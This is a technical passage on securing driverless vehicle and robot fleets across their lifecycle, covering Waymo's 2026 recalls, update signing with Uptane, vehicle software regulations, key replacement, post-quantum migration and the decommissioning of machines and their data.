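Waymo's 2026 recalls show how much an operator can rely on restricting driving. In the United States, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a driverless fleet is usually a software change. None of these defects came from an attack, but an operator could restrict driving in the same way after finding a security flaw.

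In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on 20 April an empty vehicle detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026) recorded these restrictions as an interim remedy and asked for an amended report describing the final remedy.

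According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began sending out new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, after 37 days.

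The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problem.

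| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Operating limit | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May | 3,791 | May slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Weather and map limits from 20 April | In development at the time of filing |
| 26E035, June | 3,871 | May enter freeway construction zones at speed | Freeway restrictions from 19 May | Sent to all vehicles by 29 June |
| 26E086, November | 4,488 | May enter closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | None yet on 30 November |

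Operating limits worked quickly because they needed no new driving software. But a limit only keeps vehicles away from the conditions that trigger a defect, and it works only if the operator can predict where those conditions will occur. Weather forecasts miss some floods, and road crews sometimes close a lane without notice.

Waymo also lifted its freeway restrictions twice before it had solved the problem. An operator should decide in advance what evidence will end a restriction, and gathering that evidence from driving alone is slow. Waymo had eleven incidents in 40 days, or 0.275 a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fix has cut this rate to a tenth, it would need about 109 days of equally heavy freeway driving without an incident. Even that assumes the incidents are independent, which is doubtful because three happened on one day. Tests on a closed track with many arrangements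 of cones would find a remaining fault sooner.

### How many vehicles should go first

An update can also introduce a new fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The recall covers software from a release on 20 August 2025 until another on 5 November, which suggests the August update caused the fault.

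A staged release limits the damage by starting with a few vehicles. Suppose a fault shows on 2 percent of vehicle-days, meaning that a vehicle has a 2 percent chance of showing it on any day. If the days are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in n vehicle-days is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Over three days, five vehicles provide 15 vehicle-days and a 26 percent chance of revealing the fault, while 50 vehicles provide 150 vehicle-days and a 95 percent chance. A stage with five vehicles mainly catches crude mistakes, such as a program that won't start. The 50 vehicles should also differ in age, hardware and routes, because a fault may appear only on older cameras, for example.

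A fault in an update is harder to detect if the old version sometimes shows the same symptom. Suppose emergency stops occur on 1 percent of vehicle-days with the old software and 3 percent with the new. An operator who halts the release after four stops in 150 vehicle-days will catch the worse version about two times in three, and will wrongly halt one that is no worse than the old software about once in 15.

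Each day of testing leaves a known vulnerability unpatched on the other vehicles. The operator can estimate whether this risk is greater than that of releasing a faulty update. The operator might assume a 5 percent chance that the update contains the fault described above, and that staff would halt the release on the day they first saw it. Sending a faulty version to all 500 vehicles at once would cause about ten faults. Starting with 50 vehicles for three days would cause about two on average, including the small chance of missing the fault. Waiting therefore avoids about eight faults if the update is faulty, or 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 faults on average.

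During those three days, 450 vehicles remain vulnerable. If one attack would reach them all, and a compromised vehicle is as harmful as a faulty one, waiting is worthwhile only if the daily chance of an attack is below

0.4 / (3 × 450) ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400

If the attacker has to visit each vehicle in person, the operator can finish the full test first unless it expects more than about one attack a week. A vulnerability that anyone can exploit by radio therefore justifies a very short first stage, but the fix for a weakness in a debug port can wait for the full test. If an effective restriction already blocks the radio attack, the operator can take longer to test the new version on the 50 vehicles.

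The first stage of the release also reveals the flaw, because anyone who obtains the new program can compare it with the old one and see what changed. AI models make this comparison faster. The operator should therefore assume that attackers know about the flaw from the day the first vehicle receives the fix.

### Uptane and its separate signing keys

If one key signs every update, anyone who steals it can install malicious software across the fleet. Uptane, an open standard developed by New York University and two partner institutes, divides the authority to sign updates between two servers and several keys.

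The image repository lists every approved program, and staff keep its most important keys offline. The director, a second server, keeps an inventory of each vehicle and signs instructions telling each computer which program to install. The director's keys are online because it has to respond to vehicles at any hour. A computer that makes the full set of checks installs a file only if both servers have signed the same hash for it.

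Each server divides signing among four roles. The root role names the valid keys for the other roles and can replace them. The targets role signs documents that list the hashes and sizes of files. The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of those documents, and the timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

| Keys stolen | What the attacker gains, if the attacker can also reach the vehicle's connection |
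|---|---|
| Timestamp | Can hide a new update until the old snapshot expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Can also combine genuine documents that were never released together |
| All the director's online keys | Can order any approved programs, including combinations that do not work together |
| The image repository's targets key | Can approve a malicious file, but vehicles will not install it without a matching order |
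| Targets, snapshot and timestamp on both servers | Can install any software |
| Root on one server | Can appoint new keys for every role on that server |

Small controllers that lack the memory for all these checks may verify only the director's signature. An attacker who has only the director's keys can then install malicious software on them. The example operator therefore requires full checks on every computer that can influence steering or braking.

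Uptane protects against old versions in two ways. Every signed document has a version number, and a computer rejects any document with a lower number than the last one it accepted. Documents also expire, so an attacker who blocks new ones cannot pass off an old one as current forever. Expiry depends on the vehicle's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can make expired documents look valid again.

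Mixed versions are dangerous even when every program is genuine. A planner that expects distances in metres could misread those from a new perception program that reports them in centimetres. Each computer signs a report of what it has installed, and the director uses these reports to choose a compatible set of programs. The radio link may fail partway through an update, so the example vehicle downloads and checks the whole set before switching all 20 computers to it during one restart at the depot.

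Like other signature schemes, Uptane does not help if an attacker alters a program before the staff sign it.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156 sets legal requirements for vehicle software updates. Like Regulation 155, it has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and requires a certified management system, in this case for software updates. Under that system, the manufacturer must:

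- record every software version and be able to verify which one a component is running
- identify the vehicles that need an update and confirm that it suits their configuration
- assess whether the update affects an approved function or safe operation
- protect updates and the process that delivers them from manipulation
- test the software before release and keep records of the decision.

The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and have enough power to finish an installation. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The user must be informed before the update and told afterwards whether it worked. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation.

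The regulation also introduces an identification number for the software behind each approved function. R79SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to Regulation 79 on steering. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and compare it with the approval. When an update changes an approved function, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority before releasing it.

This works well for a corrected length check, which does not change the steering. It works less well for learned models, because retraining changes millions of weights at once and nobody can list in advance everything the new model will do differently.

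### Retraining as an update

Ali and colleagues treat models trained or updated in the cloud as safety-relevant software that needs validation, rollback and audit. Retraining should therefore follow the same steps as any other fix, starting with approval of the data. An engineer who did not collect the clips checks their signatures and labels, and what share of the data came from each source.

The training tools need approval too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that machine learning relies on a long chain of libraries, often written in Python, and that mistakes in them can affect the finished model's accuracy. A library update can therefore produce a different model from the same data. The example operator records the version of every library and never changes both the data and the tools in the same retraining.

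Next, engineers compare the old and new models on the same scenes. Suppose the old model misses a pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one in 80. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced 30 others. If most of those 30 involve wheelchair users at night, the update creates a new danger for that group despite the lower total. The example operator reviews every new error by hand and rejects the new model if it misses anyone within braking distance whom the old model detected.

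This strict rule can block a model that would save more people than it endangers. The alternative is to accept the trade-off openly, with a named manager's signature and a limit on operating in scenes the new model handles worse. Engineers can also run the new model on recorded clips while the vehicles are parked, which tests it on footage from the fleet's own cameras without letting it steer.

The vehicle keeps the old model on board in case the update has to be rolled back. The model takes up only 2 GB, but the vehicle must also keep the matching tracker and planner settings, because confidence scores often shift after retraining and a planner tuned to one model may ignore detections from another.

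The operator needs to renew the assurance case before releasing a retrained model. If the old model resisted an attack in 300 trials, that is little evidence that the new one will, and the count of trials restarts at zero. Repeating every test after each retraining would take too long, so the operator records which claims depend on the model. It then repeats the spoofing and perception tests but can keep the evidence about the security chip and the braking computer.

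### Workshops, spare parts and insiders

A technician connected to a vehicle by cable can run commands that the operator blocks over the radio, so the tools in the example workshop store no permanent passwords. For each job, the technician receives a certificate that covers one vehicle and a specific list of tasks, and expires after four hours. A stolen tool is useless once its certificate expires, but a dishonest technician can still misuse the access granted for an assigned job.

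After the repair, the vehicle repeats the configuration and key checks from its first acceptance. It also needs a sensor check, because a correctly signed camera can still point in the wrong direction. If a camera is turned by one degree, the measured position of a person 50 metres ahead is off by almost 0.9 metres to one side. The technician parks the vehicle in front of a target at a known position, and the vehicle stays out of service until its sensors give the same position for the target.

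A spare part gets its keys in the same way as a new vehicle, starting from its factory certificate. The server revokes the old part's certificate so that a thief who takes the discarded part cannot use it to contact the fleet. Strict pairing of parts may make an otherwise sound vehicle impossible to repair once a supplier closes, because no new part can obtain its certificate. The operator should therefore have the contractual right and the technical means to approve a substitute itself.

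To limit what a dishonest insider can do, the example operator bars people from signing programs they wrote and requires signatures from two of three key holders for each release. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of being bribed or deceived. Requiring two of three signatures, instead of relying on a single holder, reduces an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent a year if the risks are independent. One convincing email to all three holders would undo much of that benefit, so they approve each release on separate devices and confirm its hash by telephone. The independent testing organisation receives a record of every signature.

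### Replacing keys over 15 years

Keys leak, certificates expire and staff leave, so the operator needs a routine for replacement before an emergency arises.

| Key | Replacement in the example fleet |
|---|---|
| Keys shared by two computers in a vehicle | Every year and after a repair to either computer |
| Vehicle's certificate | Every year |
| Director's online keys | Every three months |
| Image repository's offline keys | Every two years |
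| Root keys on both servers | Every five years, or as soon as one leaks |
| Hash of the start-up key, written into the chip | Never |

The server sends the new key, waits until each vehicle has used it successfully, and only then cancels the old one. If the server cancelled the old key first, a vehicle that had not received the new key could not prove its identity.

Uptane requires each replacement of the root keys to be signed with both the old and the new keys. If the root keys change twice while a vehicle is in storage for six years, the vehicle checks the two replacements in order, each with the keys it replaces.

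Anyone who can forge signatures with the old algorithm can also forge a root replacement, so the operator has to move to a new algorithm while the old one is still secure. Two announcements in late 2026 make this more urgent.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

In November 2026, Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found both weaknesses within weeks. RSA is a widely used method for signatures and encryption, and its strength depends on key length. One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys together, which would reveal the private keys.

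The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported on 5 December that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

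| Cryptography | What is known on 5 December 2026 | Consequence for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with 1024-bit keys | Google DeepMind found two weaknesses | Remove it now, including from old spare parts |
| RSA with 2048-bit keys | The Financial Times reports that the new findings do not break it | Keep it for now, but schedule its replacement |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | No public statement names or clears them | Treat their status as unknown |
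| Message authentication codes and hashes | No public statement names or clears them | Treat their status as unknown |
| US post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect them | Move to them |

The report about 2048-bit keys comes second-hand, through Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026). Telling customers that the fleet's signatures are broken would be as wrong as promising that they are safe.

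Both companies brought their own switch to the post-quantum standards forward to the first half of 2027, which is better evidence of urgency than their reassurance. A fleet operator needed to plan this switch anyway, because NIST proposed in a November 2024 draft to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, six years before a vehicle that enters service in 2026 retires.

NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. Their main drawback is size. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference is negligible for a 2 GB model. The 600 signed hashes that each vehicle sends to the testing organisation every day would grow from 58 kB to 1.5 MB, which is still easy to send. Small controllers, however, may lack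 the memory for the calculation.

During the transition, the example operator signs each update with both an old and a post-quantum signature, and updated vehicles accept it only if both are valid. An attacker would have to forge both, so a mistake in the newer method would not leave the fleet worse off. Encrypted data need attention first, because an attacker can record them today and decrypt them years later. A forged update helps an attacker only if a vehicle still accepts the old signature on its own by then.

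### Signature checks fixed in hardware

Some vehicles cannot complete this switch through software. If the permanent program that begins secure boot can check only RSA signatures, no update can add ML-DSA to it.

Adding a post-quantum check to the boot loader does not stop an attacker who can forge the old signature, because the attacker can install a different boot loader without the new check. The operator can make this attack harder by locking the storage area that holds the boot loader, so that only an updater that requires both signatures can write to it. This stops most remote attackers, but not a thief who removes the storage chip and rewrites it.

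Replacing the hardware closes the gap. If the work takes two hours per vehicle, ten technicians working 10-hour days need ten days for the fleet. Parts will probably take longer, especially if every carmaker orders them at once. For new vehicles, it is cheaper to buy chips that already support a post-quantum signature and can store several key hashes, each of which the operator can disable. An operator that does not know what its present chips support should ask the suppliers now, because they may later go out of business.

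### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A manufacturer's obligation to fix flaws depends on what it sells. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability in their product that an attacker is actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects its security.

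| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty covers even products sold before December 2027. The researcher's traffic-signal flaw alone would not trigger it, because nobody had used the flaw in an attack.

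The act also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities during a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be in use. The period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, and a warehouse robot that customers can reasonably expect to run for 15 years needs more than the minimum. Manufacturers estimate the expected use themselves and have a financial reason to keep the estimate low. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later.

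The act excludes motor vehicles and trailers that fall under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so it does not cover the example fleet's vans. It also excludes certified aviation products, equipment under the marine equipment directive, and products made solely for defence or national security. It does cover warehouse robots, depot chargers and drones that need no aviation certificate.

The vans are still covered by Regulation 155, which sets no deadline in days for dealing with weaknesses. The example operator therefore writes the act's reporting deadlines into its purchase contracts, along with 15 years of support from the delivery of the last vehicle.

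## Taking a system out of service

When a vehicle's support contract ends, its computers still hold keys, maps and recordings. How the vehicle leaves service determines what this data puts at risk.

| Event | What changes | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| End of support | The machine works but gets no more fixes | Integrity, because flaws found later stay open |
| Resale | Somebody else owns the machine | Confidentiality of the old owner's data, and integrity of commands if old logins still work |
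| Loss or capture | An adversary gets the machine before anyone can prepare it | Confidentiality, and accountability if the adversary signs messages with its keys |
| Dismantling | Parts go to several buyers or to a furnace | Confidentiality, and accountability if records disappear too |
| Closure of the maker | Servers and updates stop | Availability at first, integrity later |

### What ISO/SAE 21434 requires

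ISO/SAE 21434 treats the end of support and decommissioning separately, because a vehicle can be driven for years without fixes. A company needs a procedure for telling customers that support is ending and must make its security requirements for decommissioning available. ISO/SAE (2021) requires vulnerability management only until support ends. The German position paper *End of Cybersecurity* contrasts this with UN Regulation 155, under which manufacturers and suppliers must keep their security processes running indefinitely.

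*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports criticism that the standard is abstract. Companies can also leave decommissioning to one another, so that none takes responsibility for it. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source vehicle software project, leaves the decommissioning clause to the company that builds its software into a vehicle (*ISO/SAE 21434:2021(E)*). An operator therefore needs its own decommissioning procedure.

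### Eight steps in a fixed order

*Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) describes retiring a connected device largely as undoing its set-up. The owner removes data and keys, including copies on other companies' servers, and then discards the device or hands it over. The operator in the paper's example retires a device in eight steps.

| Step | What the operator does | What can happen otherwise |
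|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve records | Copies whatever a law or an open claim requires and checks it against the testing organisation's hashes | Erasure destroys evidence |
| 2. Settle accounts | Closes the vehicle's logins to outside services or transfers them to the buyer | A former user can still send commands |
| 3. Revoke certificates | Cancels the vehicle's certificates and blocks its chips' serial numbers | Somebody uses an old computer to pose as a fleet vehicle |
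| 4. Remove from fleet services | Deletes the vehicle from the order, map and update servers | The servers keep sending it customers' addresses |
| 5. Erase or destroy storage | Treats every drive and memory chip in all 20 computers | A buyer reads the data |
| 6. Check the erasure | Looks for errors and missed areas | Nobody notices a failed command |
| 7. Control reusable parts | Registers the parts worth keeping and destroys the rest | Old data or keys enter another vehicle |
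| 8. Record the disposal | Signs a certificate for every storage device | Nobody notices a missing drive |

The law and possible claims determine how long the operator must keep records. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A claim over a vehicle sold in 2027 and scrapped in 2042 could therefore arise until 2052. Fifteen years of cycle summaries need only about 2 TB per vehicle, so storage is cheap, but the summaries show where the vehicle went. The operator keeps collision records for the full 25 years and deletes ordinary summaries as soon as the law allows.

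Preserved recordings need a new encryption key, because step 5 destroys the old one. The operator also keeps the vehicle's public keys and the date of revocation, so that investigators can still check signatures made before that date.

Revoking a retired vehicle's certificate is safer than waiting for it to expire. Each certificate lasts a year, so an unrevoked one would stay valid for six months on average after the vehicle retired. With 33 retirements a year, about 17 retired vehicles could log in at any time. Blocking the serial numbers matters too, because a computer could otherwise use its factory certificate to request a new operator certificate.

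### Clearing, purging and destroying

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, sets out three methods of removing data. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary write commands or resets the machine to its factory state. It protects only against people who read the drive through its normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but leaves the drive potentially usable. Destroying gives the same protection and makes the drive unusable.

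Clearing is unreliable on flash memory, which solid-state drives and many small devices use. Before the drive's controller can overwrite a page of flash, it must erase a whole block of pages, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The controller therefore writes the new version to an empty page, marks the old page as invalid and erases it later. Until then, the old data remain on the chip. Drives also have spare memory that a computer cannot address. In the July 2025 draft of the guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe an example drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which 900 GB is accessible. An overwrite could miss the other 124 GB.

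Giese and Noubir (2021), in *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, tested whether deleted data survives on a 4 GB chip of the type most common in the smart speakers they studied. They wrote a 310-byte pattern into 200 files, formatted the data area and repeatedly filled it with new files. Copies of the pattern survived for a long time. The controller erased more of them when the chip sat idle for hours, but owners usually unplug a speaker soon after resetting it. All the chips with a built-in controller supported a secure deletion command, but none of the speakers used it.

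The final guide recommends purging over clearing wherever possible, according to Phonecheck's *What NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changes for Device Sanitization*, a vendor's summary. The guide leaves most technical details to the IEEE 2883 standard. The draft warns that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave readable portions, and it advises against shredding for all but the least sensitive data. The example operator purges working drives and has the rest melted down.

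### Destroying the key

Destroying an encrypted drive's key purges the drive in a fraction of a second, while overwriting a 4 TB drive at 2 GB a second takes 33 minutes. This method works only if the drive encrypted all its data from the start and no copy of the key survives. If the workshop backs up each vehicle's storage key so that it can rescue recordings from damaged computers, anyone who obtains the backup can still read the drive after the vehicle has destroyed its own copy of the key.

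Destroying the key leaves the encrypted data on the drive, so they stay secret only as long as the encryption remains unbroken. The example operator therefore destroys the key and then uses the drive's command for erasing all blocks.

Reading a purged drive through its normal interface is not a reliable check, because the drive can return only zeros while old data remain on its chips. According to the draft, checking the command's completion status, any errors and the drive's condition is sufficient in most cases. The example operator also tests one drive of each model by filling it with a known pattern, purging it and paying a laboratory to read the chips directly.

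The disposal certificate lists the drive's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how the result was checked, the destination, and the name and signature of the person responsible. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that such certificates show only what happened to the drives that arrived. The operator therefore compares the certificates with the component lists. If 33 retired vehicles contained 660 computers with one drive each and there are 655 certificates, five drives are unaccounted for.

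### What researchers found on used machines

Many owners sell their devices without erasing their data. Giese and Noubir bought 86 used Echo Dot speakers, and their table lists 57 of them (66 percent) as not reset, although their text gives 61 percent. All 13 speakers sold as broken still held the previous owner's data. They also recovered traces of data from speakers that owners had reset.

Car dealers often fail to delete earlier owners' data from the cars they sell. Smalley, in *Study finds many European car resellers fail to delete driver data*, reports on an audit by Privacy4Cars, a watchdog that also sells deletion software. Its undercover shopper visited 46 dealers, 35 of which said they always delete personal data, but found earlier owners' data in 40 of 70 test drives. The watchdog's overall figure for Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy is higher, at four in five resold cars.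 A British barrister concluded that dealers have a legal duty to delete the data and that failing to do so may be a reportable breach.

Some of the data left in a discarded entertainment unit can put another vehicle at risk. For *Privacy Implications of Personally Identifiable Information in Discarded Vehicle Entertainment Systems*, Acharya, Papadopoulos and colleagues bought an unstated number of BMW, Jeep and Honda units for $20 to $100 each. They found contacts, locations, photos and a login token for Honda's online service. If the previous owner used the same account for a new Honda, somebody with the token could track that car, unlock it and start its engine. Former users can also keep access to a vehicle. Packet Storm's *Hacker Finds Old Tesla Parts On eBay Full Of User Data* mentions a man who could still unlock and start rented Fords long after returning them.

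Data can survive in used robots and scrapped vehicles, but the evidence consists mostly of single cases, which don't show how often this happens. In Tom's Guide's *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?*, Giese describes a used robot vacuum that still held room maps and Wi-Fi credentials after a factory reset. He located its former owner's home from the router's address. According to iTnews' *Dead cars tell tales by storing data that's never wiped*, a researcher found years of location data in a BYD communication unit from a Polish salvage yard.

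Old data can even turn up in products sold as new. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (*In Search of Lost Data*, 2025) recovered earlier users' data from 75 of 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, most of them bought in 2018. They took this as a sign that manufacturers had reused memory chips, and found no other reliable indicator of reuse. A file on a drive may therefore not come from its buyer, so the example operator purges every storage part before installing it to keep investigators from attributing another machine's records to the vehicle.

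### One shared key or 500 separate keys

Suppose somebody opens a single scrapped computer and extracts the key with which it identifies itself and encrypts its storage and messages.

| | One key for all 500 vehicles | One key for each vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the attacker can impersonate | Any vehicle | One retired vehicle, until the server revokes its certificate |
| What the attacker can read | Stored or recorded data from any vehicle, if the attacker can obtain them | Data from that vehicle only |
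| What the operator must do | Replace the key in the other 499 vehicles | Confirm that it has revoked the certificate |

Replacing the shared key is slow because the attacker also has the old key, so the operator can't use it to encrypt and send the new one. If technicians need 15 minutes per vehicle to install the new key by cable, the work takes about 125 hours.

A shared key is also much more likely to leak. Assume that each scrapped computer has a 1 percent chance of giving up its key and that the operator scraps one such computer from each of 33 vehicles a year. The chance of at least one leak is

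1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 28 percent a year

After 500 retirements over 15 years, it exceeds 99 percent. With separate keys, the same leaks would expose about five retired vehicles on average.

Separate keys do not solve this problem for the perception model, because every vehicle carries the same weights.

### Lost and captured machines

An operator cannot carry out the eight steps on a stolen vehicle. The operator can send an erase command, but the thief can block the radio link. The example operator therefore protects stored video with a key that the vehicle can calculate only with two random numbers. The security chip holds one, and the server supplies the other after the morning's attestation. When a vehicle disappears, the operator deletes every copy of the server's number. The video then stays unreadable even if the thief later extracts the other number from the chip.

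This protection fails if the thief takes a vehicle that is switched on, because the complete key is in its working memory. It also makes access to the video depend on the server. The operator accepts this dependence for old recordings, which the vehicle does not need for driving.

When a vehicle is stolen, the operator immediately stops sending it orders, maps and updates. The operator's server still accepts the vehicle's position reports, which may help the police find it, but marks them as untrusted. Investigators treat anything the vehicle signs after the theft as doubtful. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that in some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach even if nobody discloses the information.

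A drone that an opponent might capture should carry as little sensitive data as possible. A captor gains much less from a map of the area the drone will cover and keys that expire the same evening than from a full map and permanent keys.

### Copies in the cloud and in trained models

Erasing a vehicle's drives does not remove its position reports and video clips from the operator's servers and backups. Cloud customers usually cannot reach the physical drives, so destroying the encryption key may be their only way to purge data. The example operator encrypts each vehicle's cloud data with a separate key, because destroying a shared key would erase the whole fleet's data.

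Removing a vehicle's data from a trained model is much harder. A vehicle may have supplied only 200 of 100,000 training clips, but those clips affected the weights and every later training step built on the result, so engineers cannot simply subtract the clips' influence. The dependable method is to train a new model without the clips and repeat the tests. Doing this after every retirement would mean training 33 new models a year.

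Engineers could divide the clips into ten groups, train a model on each and combine the models' outputs. To remove a vehicle's clips, they would then need to retrain only one model, but the vehicle would have to run ten models within its 100-millisecond cycle. Other methods adjust the finished weights to weaken the influence of particular clips. These take less computation, but it is difficult to prove that no trace of the clips remains.

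Retiring a vehicle is by itself a weak reason to delete the clips it recorded, because a street scene remains useful after the vehicle is gone. A deletion request from a person in a clip, or from a household selling its robot, is a stronger reason. After such a request, the example operator deletes the clips, runs the next scheduled training without them and later removes the older models that vehicles keep for rollback.

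### When the maker closes

In December 2024 Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was shutting down. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that the robots had cost parents several hundred dollars and that the company expected all of them to stop working, probably within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* attributes the closure to the lead investor's last-minute withdrawal from a critical funding round.

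Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that owners could run at home in place of the company's cloud service. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the servers would close by 30 January, and after that a robot would work only if its owner had installed a final update and set up OpenMoxie. This helped owners who read the message in time and could follow the instructions. In a case study of the closure, Jonas, Tanaka and Su identify missed opportunities to prepare users.

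Fisker's electric cars depended less on the cloud. After the company went bankrupt in 2024, the cars could still be driven without its data but would lose updates, remote access and diagnostics, according to The Drive's *Fisker Buyer Will Pay for Critical EV Service Data, Saving Bankruptcy Deal*. American Lease, which was buying more than 3,000 of the cars, agreed to pay another $2.5 million over five years for the data. Its original purchase agreement covered cloud software only for its own vehicles (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

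American Lease then agreed to provide connected services to private owners also. EV Magazine's *When the Server Goes Dark* reports that the arrangement collapsed when the company asked the owners' association to pay 58 percent of the operating costs. Owners lost remote functions and could not get the software for a critical recall. The loss of connected services also became an integrity problem, because the cars remained in use with a known defect.

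A maker can prepare for its own closure by designing machines that can do their main task without its servers. It can also sign an instruction in advance that replaces its root update keys with new ones, and leave that instruction with an independent organisation. If the maker closes, the organisation can pass control of updates to a successor. But anyone who stole both the signed instruction and the new keys could install software on every machine, so different organisations should hold the instruction and the keys.

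### Disabling machines or letting owners maintain them

If no successor takes over, the machine can either stop working for good or remain in its owner's hands without official fixes.

The argument for disabling the van is that it endangers other people. Pedestrians never agreed to share a road with a van whose security flaws nobody will repair, and few owners could repeat the tests that its driving software needs. For example, Electrek reports that Fisker owners cannot simply take over the safety-critical software, which came from Magna and other suppliers. They have worked mainly on entertainment, connectivity and diagnostics.

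Owners should be able to maintain their machines because the machines may have years of use left. In Engadget, Giese argues that people who control a robot's software can repair it and keep using it even after the maker goes bankrupt. A remote disabling function is also dangerous because an attacker who gains access to it can stop every machine at once, and makers can use it against their customers. Tom's Hardware describes an engineer whose robot vacuum stopped working after he blocked its data collection. He says that a remote kill command was sent to the vacuum, which he later got running offline. It is unclear from his account whether the maker disabled it deliberately or an automatic rule did.

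The choice between the two should depend on how much harm the system could do. A toy robot or a vacuum can injure few people, so its owner should receive the software and keys needed to maintain it, and the maker should disconnect it from the cloud rather than disable it. A driverless van should lose permission to drive on public roads unless a qualified company takes over its maintenance. The example operator announces the last day of driving two years in advance, and each vehicle applies the restriction only while parked at the depot. After that, a buyer can still use the vehicle at low speed on a closed site, or install a new maintainer's keys and apply for approval again.
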